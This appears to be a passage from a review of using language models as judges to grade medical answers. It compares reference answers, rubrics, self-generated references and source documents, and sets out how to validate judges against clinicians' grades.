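Tuning makes most sense for a hospital that will grade thousands of similar answers by one marking scheme and must keep the data in-house. It mainly takes up physicians' time. Buckley and colleagues suggest starting with 50 to 100 answers from both weak and strong answerers, each graded by at least two physicians. Physicians in the project described earlier took ten minutes to grade each record summary. At that rate, two physicians would spend a total of about 31 hours grading 93 answers. The hospital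 would need much of this grading anyway, to check any judge against physicians. It may have to repeat some of the work whenever it changes the answerer or the marking scheme.

Evaluators can also combine a tuned judge with a stronger one. Huang and colleagues measured how confident their tuned judges were in each verdict and sent the less confident half to GPT-4. This raised one judge's average score across several tests from 69.7 to 77.5, at half the cost of using GPT-4 alone, which scored 78.9. A hospital that cannot send data outside could pass the uncertain answers to its own physicians instead, which Huang and colleagues suggest but did not test.

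## Giving the judge a reference answer, a rubric or its own answer

Evaluators must also decide what to give the judge besides the question and the answer being judged. With a reference answer or a rubric, the judge needs less knowledge of its own. A source document such as a treatment guideline also helps, but the judge has to find the right passage and apply it. Working out its own answer first gives the judge a fixed answer to compare with, but no new knowledge.

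### Reference answers

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much a reference answer helps a judge on questions it cannot answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each question. One asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer, failing it if any part was wrong. Five of the models then judged the answers. The table gives each judge's kappa with the human markers, without a reference and with a human-written one.

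| Judge | Questions the judge answered correctly | Questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.16 → 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 → 0.73 | 0.13 → 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 → 0.54 | 0.08 → 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 → 0.43 | 0.18 → 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge was close to chance on the questions it answered incorrectly itself. The same judges did well on those questions once they had the reference, so they mostly lacked the right answer. Those questions are probably harder, which could make the answers harder to judge for other reasons, but such reasons would explain less of the failure. This is more direct evidence that knowledge matters when judging without a reference than the weak correlations across questions described earlier.

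The table slightly overstates how much the reference helps. The human markers had the same reference, so some of the extra agreement may come from working with the same text. Several of the kappas also have margins of error above 0.1, and the groups contain different shares of right answers. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.81 therefore does not show that it judged best on the questions it was least able to answer.

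An hour of an expert's time per question is expensive, while a model can write a reference in seconds. Krumdick and colleagues tested whether model-written references are good enough by comparing several kinds of reference across the five judges, using only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Kappa was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had checked. The margins of error overlap, and the researchers conclude that checking a model's answers is enough.

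Using a reference without checking it is risky. When the researchers edited the human references to make them wrong, kappa fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference, because the judges failed correct answers that didn't match. A reference taken from a different question did not lower kappa (0.50), presumably because the judges could tell that it was irrelevant. Mistakes can be common in unchecked references. GPT-4 wrote the references that came with the 40 MT-Bench questions, and 15 of them had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. Newer models will make fewer mistakes, but those will tend to be on hard questions, where a correct reference would be most useful.

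Medical references also go out of date. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, experts grading open answers threw out 167 of 1,200 items because the question was unclear, poor or outdated.

### When the reference is only one right answer

Suppose the question is which antibiotic to give for a simple bladder infection in an otherwise healthy woman who is not pregnant, and the reference is "nitrofurantoin, 100 mg twice a day for five days". An answer that recommends a single 3-gram dose of fosfomycin is also correct, because guidelines list both drugs among the first choices. But a judge that compares this answer with the reference will mark it wrong, because the drug, dose and duration all differ. Without the reference, the judge might have passed it. Another answer repeats the nitrofurantoin regimen exactly, then adds that it works just as well in severe kidney failure.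 That is false and dangerous, because failing kidneys do not get enough of the drug into the urine and it can build up in the body. The judge may still pass this answer because it contains everything in the reference.

The Polish exam study found both kinds of error. Its judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had the official answers and reached a kappa of 0.649 with the medical experts on 743 answers. The experts passed 220 of these and the judge passed 270. These figures imply that the judge passed about 83 of the 523 wrong answers and failed about 33 of the 220 right ones.

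To find the source of such errors, a senior physician reviewed 74 answers on which one expert had disagreed with all seven AI judges in another set, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The physician dropped three because the official answer no longer matched medical knowledge. The table shows the most common features of the other 71, and an answer could have more than one.

| Feature of the answer | Expert passed it, judges failed it | Expert failed it, judges passed it |
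|---|---|---|
| Fits the question, but not as the official answer intended | 19 | 1 |
| Less specific than the official answer | 8 | 4 |
| Contains an error in material that nobody asked for | 0 | 14 |
| Uses a medical term that does not exist | 2 | 12 |
| Misspells or miswrites a medical term | 1 | 9 |

Three answers in the top row were to questions that originally asked which of five statements was false. Without the options, the models made up their own false statements, which answered the question as worded but could not match the official answer. The invented terms were often hybrids of Polish with English or Latin, and the judges accepted them when they could guess the meaning.

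These are cases of disagreement, so they do not show how often each error occurs. One expert supplied 28 of the 71 cases, and the researchers later discarded that expert's marks because they differed from the other experts' marks on control questions. Without that expert's cases, the top row falls from 20 answers to 7, but all 14 answers with errors in unrequested material remain. The evidence is therefore stronger that judges miss errors outside the reference. All seven judges missed these errors, so a vote among them would not have helped.

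Some judges err mostly by being too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about statutes, compared a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with those of human raters. Agreement was 88.3%, but the judge failed 15% of the answers the raters passed and passed only 3% of those they failed. For example, it would reject an answer that fitted the facts but lacked detail. The raters were two of the paper's authors, who had the official answers and legal documents. The task did not require legal training.

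One remedy is to list every acceptable answer instead of just one. This is feasible for the bladder infection because the list of recommended drugs is short. For a question about managing a complicated case, an expert would have to think of every reasonable plan, so it is easier to write down what a good plan must contain.

### Rubrics

A rubric does this, though loosely worded criteria still call for medical knowledge, as in the earlier blood-pressure example. For the wasp sting, a physician might write:

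- "Gives the epinephrine dose as 0.5 mg, injected into the muscle of the outer thigh."
- "Recommends a period of observation that suits the severity of the reaction."

The judge must supply most of the medical knowledge needed to apply the observation criterion, whereas the dose criterion requires little beyond vocabulary. Assessing a response that suggests two hours requires knowing that symptoms can return after the patient seems well, and that someone who needed several injections should stay longer than someone who recovered after one.

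The physician could put that knowledge in the rubric by writing "Recommends at least 12 hours of observation" for a patient who needed three injections. But each case would then need its own criterion. A criterion that specific also has the same weakness as a reference answer, because a strict judge might fail a response that sends the patient to intensive care without giving a number of hours.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a set of health conversations with physician-written criteria that a model uses to grade responses. Some criteria apply to a single conversation, while 34 "consensus" criteria apply across many. OpenAI also published a test for graders, made up of 29,511 decisions about whether a response met a consensus criterion. Two to five physicians labelled each decision.

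The test uses macro F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying the criteria a response met and one for identifying those it did not meet. A judge that marks every criterion as met scores zero on the unmet criteria, so its macro F1 cannot exceed 0.5. Macro F1 therefore corrects the fault in ordinary F1 that gave careless judges high scores in earlier examples.

*MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building clinical models, tested Google's open model Gemma-4-31B this way. The model scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, while the physicians scored 0.672 when each was compared with the others who had labelled the same response. A model can score higher than the physicians without knowing more medicine. If it tends to give the verdict that most physicians would give, it will agree with them more often than they agree with a colleague who has unusual views.

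Neither score is high, and the disagreement among physicians suggests that the consensus criteria leave a lot to judgment. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, found similar disagreement with a wider set of criteria. Two physicians who judged the same responses agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.512. When the criteria were added up into a score for each case, the two physicians' scores differed by an average of 0.235, where 1 is full marks. The paper also tested models as graders on a small part of OpenAI's original test. They scored between 0.667 and 0.674, while physicians scored 0.728, so models do not always outscore physicians.

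Two judges with the same rubric can also differ in strictness, and which one is stricter can depend on the type of criterion. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1, the original HealthBench grader, on criteria written for a single conversation, but stricter on the consensus criteria. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only when the same judge has graded them all, and does not compare its scores with published ones.

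A rubric also reflects the standards of the place where its authors practise. *ClinConsensus* counts it as a failure when a response misses criteria based on Chinese guidelines, regulations or access to care. Advice that misses these criteria could be correct in Boston, but the judge will still mark it as a failure unless someone rewrites the rubric.

### A case where the rubric does nearly all the work

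*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement. In its benchmark, PhysAssistBench, a model helps a physician over four turns by looking up a patient's records, questioning a simulated patient and suggesting what to do. GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, judges each turn. It receives the response, the rubric and the correct information from the patient's record, then passes or fails each criterion. On 3,864 criteria, it agreed with trained human annotators 95.37% of the time, and agreement was above 91% for every type of task and criterion.

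Little of this agreement is due to chance. The model that wrote the responses met about 70% of the criteria, so a judge that passed everything would agree with the annotators roughly 70% of the time. If the judge and the annotators each passed 70% of the criteria, kappa would be about 0.89.

The judge did not need to recall much medicine for this result. Many of the criteria concern whether the response reports a value correctly, takes account of earlier turns or makes something up, which the judge could check against the record. Some concern clinical interpretation, but the labels for those came from trained annotators rather than physicians. The result shows that a small judge can apply well-specified criteria about as well as a careful reader, but not that it would agree with physicians about whether a treatment plan is sensible.

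All the responses in the check also came from one model, GLM-5, which had the highest average score of the 14 models tested. The weakest, Qwen3.5-4B, met about half of the criteria, and its responses may fail in ways that GLM-5's rarely do. Du and colleagues use the same judge to rank all 14 models, so judging errors that occur only on other models' responses could change the ranking without affecting the 95% figure.

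### The judge's own answer

If nobody has written a reference or a rubric, the judge can supply its own reference. Lin and colleagues tested this by having each judge answer the question in a separate step, then putting that answer in the judging prompt in place of an expert's reference. They prompted the judge to solve the problem again, then compare its new solution with both the reference and the answer it was grading.

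This made judging accuracy depend much more on answering accuracy. The partial correlation between the two rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of 33 combinations of judge and question set, up from none. Lin and colleagues argue that exam scores then become a reliable guide to choosing a judge.

A higher correlation does not necessarily mean better verdicts. Self-reference makes the judge behave more like the simple model described earlier, which passes only answers that match its own. If the judge's own answer for the wasp sting is to give antihistamines first, it will fail epinephrine and pass an antihistamine. The correlation rises partly because the judge's mistakes carry over into its verdicts.

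Whether this helps overall depends on how often the judge is right. The hypothetical judge in the earlier worked example answered 75 of 100 questions correctly and gave 77 correct verdicts. The table below shows how its results would change if it strictly followed its own answers and if, on the questions it got wrong, a third of the wrong answers it judged repeated its mistake. The right-hand column shows a weaker judge that answers 40 questions correctly but otherwise behaves the same way.

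| | Judge that answers 75% correctly | Judge that answers 40% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts without its own answer as reference | 77 | about 72 |
| Correct verdicts with it | 85 | about 57 |

The better judge becomes much stricter, passing 5 wrong answers instead of 19 and failing 10 right answers instead of 4. The weaker judge fails half of the right answers because it got those questions wrong itself.

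Real judges do not follow their own answers so strictly, but Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern. On their college-level exam questions, self-reference improved judging only for models that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. They warn that this threshold will differ between sets of questions. It should be higher, for instance, where models tend to share misconceptions, because agreement between two answers is then weaker evidence that they are right.

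Krumdick and colleagues also tested giving judges their own answers as references. When the judges chose the better of two answers, this increased all five judges' agreement with the human markers on questions the judges had answered correctly. GPT-4o's kappa, for example, rose from 0.78 to 0.86. On questions they had answered incorrectly, agreement fell for four of the five judges and stayed the same for the other. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on these questions, but rose to 0.83 with a human reference. When the judges graded one answer at a time, using their own answers as references had smaller and less consistent effects.

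The method has another drawback when the judge is also one of the models under test. A model's answer will usually match the reference if the same model wrote both. Krumdick and colleagues found that this made judges even more lenient towards their own wrong answers.

### Source documents

For some tasks, the judge needs the material that the answerer worked from. An error in a discharge summary, for example, is often a statement that sounds plausible but contradicts the patient's record. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), from the company Hosho, gives a non-medical example. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it found one that gave a price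 of $100 to $300 per square foot.

Kumar and colleagues had three judges decide whether 1,100 claims had support in a document, both with and without showing them the document. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but paying more made very little difference to accuracy. These results are partly true by definition, because the correct verdict depends on what the document says, which a judge can't work out from general knowledge. A question about treating a wasp sting is different, because a capable judge may already know what the guideline says.

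They also tested whether a reference answer can replace the source. The table shows balanced accuracy at spotting errors in news summaries and at judging answers to questions with a single right answer.

| What the judge saw | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

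The reference was the better aid on single-answer questions. On summaries, it didn't help on its own, and it made the judge less accurate when added to the source article. Two good summaries of the same article can include different facts, and the judge treated true sentences as errors when the reference did not contain them. It flagged 31% of correct sentences as errors when given only the article, and 70% when also given the reference. Many medical texts are more like these summaries than like single-answer questions. A judge that checks a discharge summary against the patient's record may therefore do worse if it is also given a reference summary written by a physician.

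The judge can find almost as many errors when it sees only a small part of the source. On answers written from retrieved passages, it found 92.7% of errors with the full source and 90.8% with only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. This would greatly reduce the computation needed to check long medical records. It may work poorly for finding omissions, though, because the sentences closest to an answer's claims will not necessarily include what the answer leaves out.

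Giving the judge the wrong document is worse than giving it none. The judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer with a source that belonged to a different question, 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. A judge that retrieves guidelines automatically could use the wrong document if, for example, it finds advice for children when the patient is an adult. In one test, requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per answer, with almost no increase in missed errors.

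*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by the medical software vendor Augnito, describes a judge that retrieves outside knowledge to check notes a model has written from conversations between physicians and patients. One patient had burning stomach pain and had taken ibuprofen every day for six months without food. The physician never said "peptic ulcer", but a good note would list it as a likely diagnosis. A judge instructed to flag everything not said aloud would label that diagnosis a fabrication. Across 100 conversations, such a judge flagged 35.2% of the statements in the notes, while human annotators flagged 10.4%.

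The researchers then rewrote the instructions to allow reasonable clinical inferences. They also had the judge look up each statement in standard lists of medical terms, diagnoses and drug names, where it could find, for instance, that Glucophage is a brand of metformin. The share of flagged statements fell to 9.1%. Because they made both changes at once, the result doesn't show how much the lookups contributed. The new instructions also tell the judge to choose "hallucinated" only as a last resort, which would lower the rate on its own. And even if two graders each flag about a tenth of the statements, they may not flag the same ones.

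These lists help with vocabulary but don't specify which treatment to give. Looking up current treatment guidelines could help a judge avoid the problem, raised earlier, of models still accepting an old fact after learning its replacement. The judge would still have to work out which guideline applies to the patient.

The aids also differ in who has to do the work. The table shows what each aid requires, which errors it prevents and which it can introduce.

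| Aid | What it needs | What it fixes | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | An expert to write or check an answer to every question, and to keep it up to date | Verdicts on questions the judge cannot answer | Fails correct alternatives; passes errors in material the reference does not cover; a wrong reference is worse than none |
| Rubric | Physicians to write specific criteria, often for each case | Grading of long answers that can be right in many ways | Vague criteria still need clinical judgment; very specific ones can fail good alternatives; local standards may not apply elsewhere |
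| Judge's own answer | A judge that answers most questions in the field correctly | Leniency towards wrong answers, when the judge knows the right one | Fails correct answers and passes shared mistakes when the judge is wrong; can favour the judge's own answers |
| Source documents | The right record, passage or guideline for each answer | Errors that only a comparison with the source can reveal | The wrong document causes false alarms; selected extracts may hide omissions |

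## Validating a judge against clinicians and other experts

None of these aids guarantees good verdicts, so someone has to compare the judge's grades with experts' grades before relying on them. The check has to cover the whole setup, meaning the model, the prompt and any reference answer or rubric. It has six steps:

1. Sample answers from every answerer that the judge will grade, including enough wrong ones.
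2. Have at least two clinicians grade each answer independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or who wrote the answer.
3. Measure how well the clinicians agree with one another.
4. Measure the judge's agreement with the clinicians in the same way.
5. Report each criterion separately, with a confidence interval.
6. Repeat the check when the judge, the prompt or the answerers change.

### Sampling the answers

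The sample has to cover every answerer because a judge can grade one model's answers accurately and be far too generous with another's, as MedGemma was in the French study. Wrong answers are usually scarce. If a judge catches 90% of them, estimating that rate to within five percentage points takes about 140 wrong answers. An answerer that is wrong 10% of the time would have to write about 1,400 answers to produce that many.

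Some published checks are much smaller. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, four clinicians checked the judge's scores on nine answers. A judge that scored eight of nine answers correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere from 52% to nearly 100%. The researchers also chose answers whose average scores ranged from 1.8 to 4.8. A judge can rank such different answers correctly and still fail to tell similar ones apart.

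One way to find more wrong answers is to pick those that the judge has already failed. Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, did this with answers to questions about eye conditions posted under YouTube videos. Their judge was a vote among open models, which compared each answer with an ophthalmologist's reference answer. The published accuracy scores imply that it failed only 296 of 6,400 answers, so a random sample of 640 would have contained about 30 of them. The researchers instead filled roughly half of the sample with failed answers.

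Of the 296 failed answers in the sample, 218 came from one weak model, GPT-OSS-20b, and only four came from GPT-5.2, so the sample provides little evidence about how the judge handles a strong model's mistakes. The sample's agreement rate also does not apply to the full set, because each passed answer in the sample represents about 18 in the full set. If clinicians had found errors in 20 of the roughly 340 passed answers in the sample, the full set would contain about 360 errors that the judge had missed, more than the number of answers it failed.

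### Independent grades

Validating a judge requires at least two clinicians, and often a third. In the larger part of MedQADE, the German flashcard benchmark, the first two physicians reached no agreed verdict on 15% of 18,000 answers. A third physician's grade settled 92% of those.

Clinicians should record their own scores before they discuss them. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six Rwandan clinicians grade answers to questions from community health workers. Two clinicians scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, then met with a supervisor to bring their scores within one point of each other. The discussion gives a carefully considered standard, but the researchers kept no record of how the scores changed, so nobody can tell how well the clinicians agreed when they worked alone.

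In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026), two physicians graded each answer without seeing each other's grades, then settled their disagreements, with a third physician's help if necessary. The researchers published both the original and the agreed grades.

### The leave-one-out yardstick

A judge's agreement with clinicians means little unless it is compared with the clinicians' agreement with one another. MedQADE is well suited to this comparison because ten physicians all graded the same 1,000 answers to its 200 core questions. Philipp and colleagues compared each physician's verdicts with the majority verdict of the other nine, then averaged the results. They also compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of all ten physicians.

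| Comparison | Kappa | Percent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One physician with another, average of all 45 pairs | 0.612 | 84.1% |
| One physician with the majority of the other nine | 0.709 | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the majority of all ten | 0.694 | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini with the majority of all ten | 0.616 | 84.5% |

Comparing the judges' agreement with a majority of ten physicians to the agreement between pairs of physicians unfairly favors the judges, and makes both appear at least as good as a physician. Both physicians in a pair make mistakes, while a majority of ten cancels most of them out. Suppose each physician gives the right verdict on 90% of answers and their mistakes are independent. Two physicians then agree on 82% of answers, but each agrees with a large majority on about 90%. A judge that is right on 85% of answers would agree with the majority on about 85%, which is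 above the 82% for pairs of physicians, even though it makes 50% more mistakes than each physician.

The leave-one-out figure removes most of this advantage, but the judge keeps a small one. The ten physicians split evenly on 21 of the 1,000 answers, and Philipp and colleagues excluded these ties from the judges' scores but not from the physicians' score. Each tie counts as a disagreement for every physician, because removing one physician leaves a five-to-four majority for the opposite verdict. Without the ties, the physicians' percent agreement would be about 90%, compared with 87.8% for Gemini. Comparing the judge with the same panels of nine would remove its remaining advantage.

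Few research teams can afford ten physicians. With two, the fair method is to measure the judge's agreement with each clinician separately and compare both results with the clinicians' agreement with each other. Some measures are too lenient to use, such as counting a verdict as right whenever it matches at least one expert. When experts disagree on a pass-or-fail question, either verdict will match someone, so the judge can't be wrong, and its score rises as the experts agree less.

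The measure of agreement also has to suit the type of grade. Li and colleagues note that healthcare studies commonly use kappa for categories and correlation for continuous scores. Correlation doesn't measure differences in strictness, so a judge that scored every answer one point higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them.

### Close is not the same as equivalent

Gemini 3 Flash's kappa has a 95% confidence interval of 0.619 to 0.754, which overlaps the physicians' interval of 0.668 to 0.746, but Philipp and colleagues caution that overlap does not establish equivalence. The intervals for GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also overlap the physicians' interval, even though Flash-Lite's kappa of 0.602 is more than 0.1 below the physicians' kappa. If overlap counted as equivalence, a judge would be more likely to appear to match physicians when tested on fewer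 answers, because smaller samples give wider intervals.

To show that a judge is equivalent to clinicians, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference they would accept, such as 0.05 in kappa. They then estimate the difference between the two on the same answers and can claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval falls within that limit.

Williams and colleagues followed this approach. One of their measures was an odds ratio for how likely a judge was to score an answer higher than the clinicians did, where 1 means equal strictness. They decided beforehand to count values between 0.8 and 1.25 as equivalent. Claude Opus 4.1 had an odds ratio of 0.88, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.08. The interval includes 1, so there is no clear evidence that Claude was harsher than the clinicians. But it also extends below 0.8, so Claude did not qualify as equivalent.

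### Questions from surgical patients, and clinical summaries

Collaco and colleagues report some of the highest agreement with physicians. They tested a judge on 1,285 exchanges between 112 surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic and an AI assistant that answers questions before and after operations. The judge gave each exchange one of four labels. It first decided whether the question was within the assistant's scope, which excludes matters such as insurance. It then decided whether the assistant had properly answered an in-scope question or rightly declined one outside its scope.

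The judge chose the same label as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852 (95% interval 0.823 to 0.882). When the labels were reduced to "correct" and "incorrect", it passed 35 of the 357 responses that the physicians had marked incorrect and failed 50 of the 928 they had marked correct. Its estimate of the assistant's overall accuracy was 71.1%, close to the physicians' 72.2%.

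The researchers gave the judge a lot of help. Its prompt set out the physicians' decisions one by one, with worked examples, and it could consult approved patient-education material. Two physicians had tried the assistant with 132 invented questions, and the team used the judge's mistakes on these to improve the prompt. They finalized the prompt before testing it on real patients' questions, so they could not have inflated the 93.1% by fitting the prompt to those questions.

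The results are less certain for rare kinds of error. The assistant wrongly engaged with an out-of-scope question only 33 times. The judge recognised 28 of these, or 84.9%, with an interval from 72.6% to 97.1%. The published intervals are probably too narrow, because each patient contributed about eleven exchanges on average and the calculation treats them as independent. The judge and the assistant ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the judge may miss some errors for the same reasons the assistant made them.

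Collaco and colleagues cite two studies in which judges also did well on clinical summaries. In Croxford and colleagues (2025), the best judge had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with human evaluators, a measure of agreement on which 1 means identical scores. In Grolleau and colleagues (2025), a panel of models checked the facts in the summaries. The panel's kappa with physicians was about 0.81, and in a statistical test it was no worse than a single human evaluator by more than a set margin.

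### Accuracy and completeness in eye care

Bulla and colleagues had a senior ophthalmologist and a resident independently grade the 640 sampled answers. The table gives the kappa for each pair of graders.

| Graders | Accuracy | Empathy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and ophthalmologist | 0.788 | 0.791 | 0.436 |
| Judge and resident | 0.745 | 0.736 | 0.471 |
| Ophthalmologist and resident | 0.664 | 0.650 | 0.572 |

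On accuracy and empathy, the judge agreed with each doctor better than the doctors agreed with each other. For accuracy, this may be partly because the ophthalmologist had written the judge's reference answers, so the judge was in effect comparing answers with the ophthalmologist's own opinion. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge also agreed well with the resident.

On completeness, the judge did worse than either doctor and gave higher scores than the ophthalmologist. The task was fairly simple, since an answer earned full marks if it addressed every medical question in the user's message. Averaging the three criteria would have hidden this weakness.

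### Five judges in Rwanda

Williams and colleagues compared five judges with the Rwandan clinicians on each of the eleven criteria. They counted a judge as equivalent on a criterion if its average score was very likely to be within 0.2 points of the clinicians' on the five-point scale.

| Judge | Criteria on which it was equivalent | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Mixed |
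| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsher on 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | More lenient on 8 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed |

The paper's discussion section says GPT-5 was equivalent to the clinicians on only one criterion, but by either count it was far from matching them. As on GRAND-ROUNDS, commercial judges differed widely in strictness. All five failed on demographic bias, giving nearly every answer a perfect score for avoiding it, while the clinicians found some answers biased.

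Even on the four criteria where Claude was equivalent, the results are weak evidence that it can replace a clinician, because equivalence here concerns average scores. A judge can match an average while misjudging individual answers. The average weighted kappa was only 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, and 0.32 between clinicians, which is also low given that they had discussed their scores. Kappa can be low when most scores are close together, so the clinicians may rarely have disagreed by much.

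The judges agreed much more with one another, with an average kappa of 0.53. Someone who checked one judge against another would have greatly overestimated the reliability of both.

Combining the judges helped a little. The best weighted combination was equivalent to the clinicians on five criteria, but the researchers chose the weights to fit those clinicians' scores, so it might do worse on new answers. Philipp and colleagues similarly searched for the best combination of judges on MedQADE, where five judges voting together had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone.

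### Omissions that matter to patients

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* uses a stricter definition of completeness. An answer is incomplete if it leaves out something that could lead a patient to make an unsafe decision or delay necessary care. The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B, the related medical model OpenBioLLM, and GPT-5 Mini on two sets of answers.

In the MedExpert dataset, clinicians marked the omissions in 540 answers and rated how harmful each omission could be. The best judge had a 0.56 chance of scoring a complete answer above an incomplete one, compared with 0.50 for guessing. On a selection of HealthBench conversations, the best judge had a 0.66 chance. That result is weaker evidence of agreement with clinicians, because GPT-4.1 decided which answers were complete by applying physicians' criteria.

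A judge this weak saves clinicians almost no work, because to catch 90% of the incomplete answers they would have to review 90% to 92% of all answers, about as many as if they picked answers at random.

A judge's F1 can rise even when it gets no better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. On the HealthBench conversations, where 77% of the answers were incomplete, adding graded examples to one of GPT-5 Mini's prompts made it flag more answers as incomplete. Its F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.67, but its chance of scoring a complete answer above an incomplete one fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

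The judges often gave different reasons from the clinicians even when their verdicts matched. When both called an answer incomplete, they cited the same main omission in 24.6% of cases, partly overlapping ones in 45.2% and entirely different ones in 30.2%. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge's was a missing list of symptoms and conditions that would make exercise unsafe. If a developer used the judge's comments to improve the answer, the clinician's warning would still be missing. GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges, classified the reasons, so these percentages are only estimates.

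### An audit of three kinds of grading

In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open models as judges of German texts from a university hospital. The models scored summaries of medical reports and nursing records, chose between pairs of discharge summaries, and looked for errors in letters to cancer patients. Specialists had already graded all the texts.

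Results for the same criterion could differ greatly between types of text. On succinctness, the judges' scores for nursing summaries differed from the experts' median by 0.31 to 0.65 points on average, which met the audit's human standard. For report summaries, the average difference was 1.05 to 1.40 points. One judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored 96% more of the report summaries too high than too low for succinctness, and its scores were 1.31 points too high on average.

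The judges did worst at choosing between discharge summaries. Their overall agreement with the experts ranged from 0.20 to 0.50 on a measure similar to kappa. The experts preferred the summary written by a person in 84.6% of comparisons, while the judge that Pakull and colleagues selected for closer analysis preferred it in 66.3%.

In the letters, the most sensitive judge caught 90% of the errors that experts had rated as major or critical, while the least sensitive caught 13%. The most sensitive judge also raised many false alarms and had the lowest overall agreement with the experts. It might still be the best of the six for someone who wants to send doubtful letters to a clinician.

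To show the practical effect of these differences, Pakull and colleagues replaced the expert panel with one of the better judges for each task. This changed 57.2% of the scores and 41.7% of the winners in the pairwise comparisons. These figures are hard to interpret because any single expert would also differ from the panel some of the time. Average error on report summaries is a fairer comparison, and every judge's was significantly higher than the human standard of 0.53 points.

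The paper also argues that judges differ most from experts on texts that the experts rate unanimously. This may largely result from the measure, which compares the spread of the judge's ratings with the spread of the experts'. When all the experts give the same rating, any other rating counts as a large difference. The judges' average error in points was slightly smaller on those texts.

The audit did not include commercial models, and all the texts came from one hospital. The audit also used only one kind of grading for each type of text, so the results can't separate the difficulty of pairwise grading from the difficulty of judging discharge summaries.

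### Why agreement is high in some studies and low in others

The results of these studies can't be ranked together, and comparisons within a study are safer, because a kappa of 0.852, an intraclass correlation of 0.818 and a 0.56 chance of ordering two answers correctly measure different things.

In the ophthalmology study, the judge graded the accuracy of answers well but their completeness poorly. To grade accuracy, it could check whether an answer contradicted the reference. The Mayo Clinic judge could likewise compare a response with approved material. A harmful omission is harder to find this way, because the judge has to work out what the patient needs to know and how much each missing point matters. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* supports this explanation. Depending on the rubric, 50% to 81% of its judges' false alarms concerned gaps that clinicians considered unimportant.

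The wording of the criteria probably matters too. Williams and colleagues contrast their results with those of HealthBench, whose developers reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all the consensus criteria. Those criteria need only a yes or no, whereas the Rwandan rubric used scores from 1 to 5 for broad qualities such as logical reasoning. The researchers gave the judges four examples of human scores but did not refine the prompt as the Mayo Clinic team had, so better instructions might have narrowed the gap.

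Disagreement among the experts explains only part of the judges' disagreement with them. The two eye doctors agreed less on completeness than on accuracy, but the judge's agreement with them fell much more. In the German audit, the experts agreed most on whether a person had written a discharge summary, with a score of 0.931. The judges' scores on that criterion ranged from 0.115 to 0.814.

Medical training doesn't explain the pattern either. MedGemma came second in Rwanda, but OpenBioLLM was close to guessing on completeness and did no better than the general model it came from. Li and colleagues similarly conclude in their review that judges often agree moderately to strongly with experts, but that their reliability varies widely between tasks.

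### Repeating the check

A small change to a judge's prompt can make an earlier validation no longer apply. Genovese and colleagues describe a medical judge whose average error on a scale from 0 to 3 was 1.20 with its original prompt, 0.94 with examples and 0.62 with written scoring guidelines. In the German audit, written rules increased every judge's average error on scored summaries but helped four of the six judges find more errors in patient letters.

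The model can also change without the user doing anything. Philipp and colleagues requested Gemini 3 Flash through the name "gemini-flash-latest", which the provider can later point to a newer model. A hospital should record the exact version it tested and, if possible, request that version by name.

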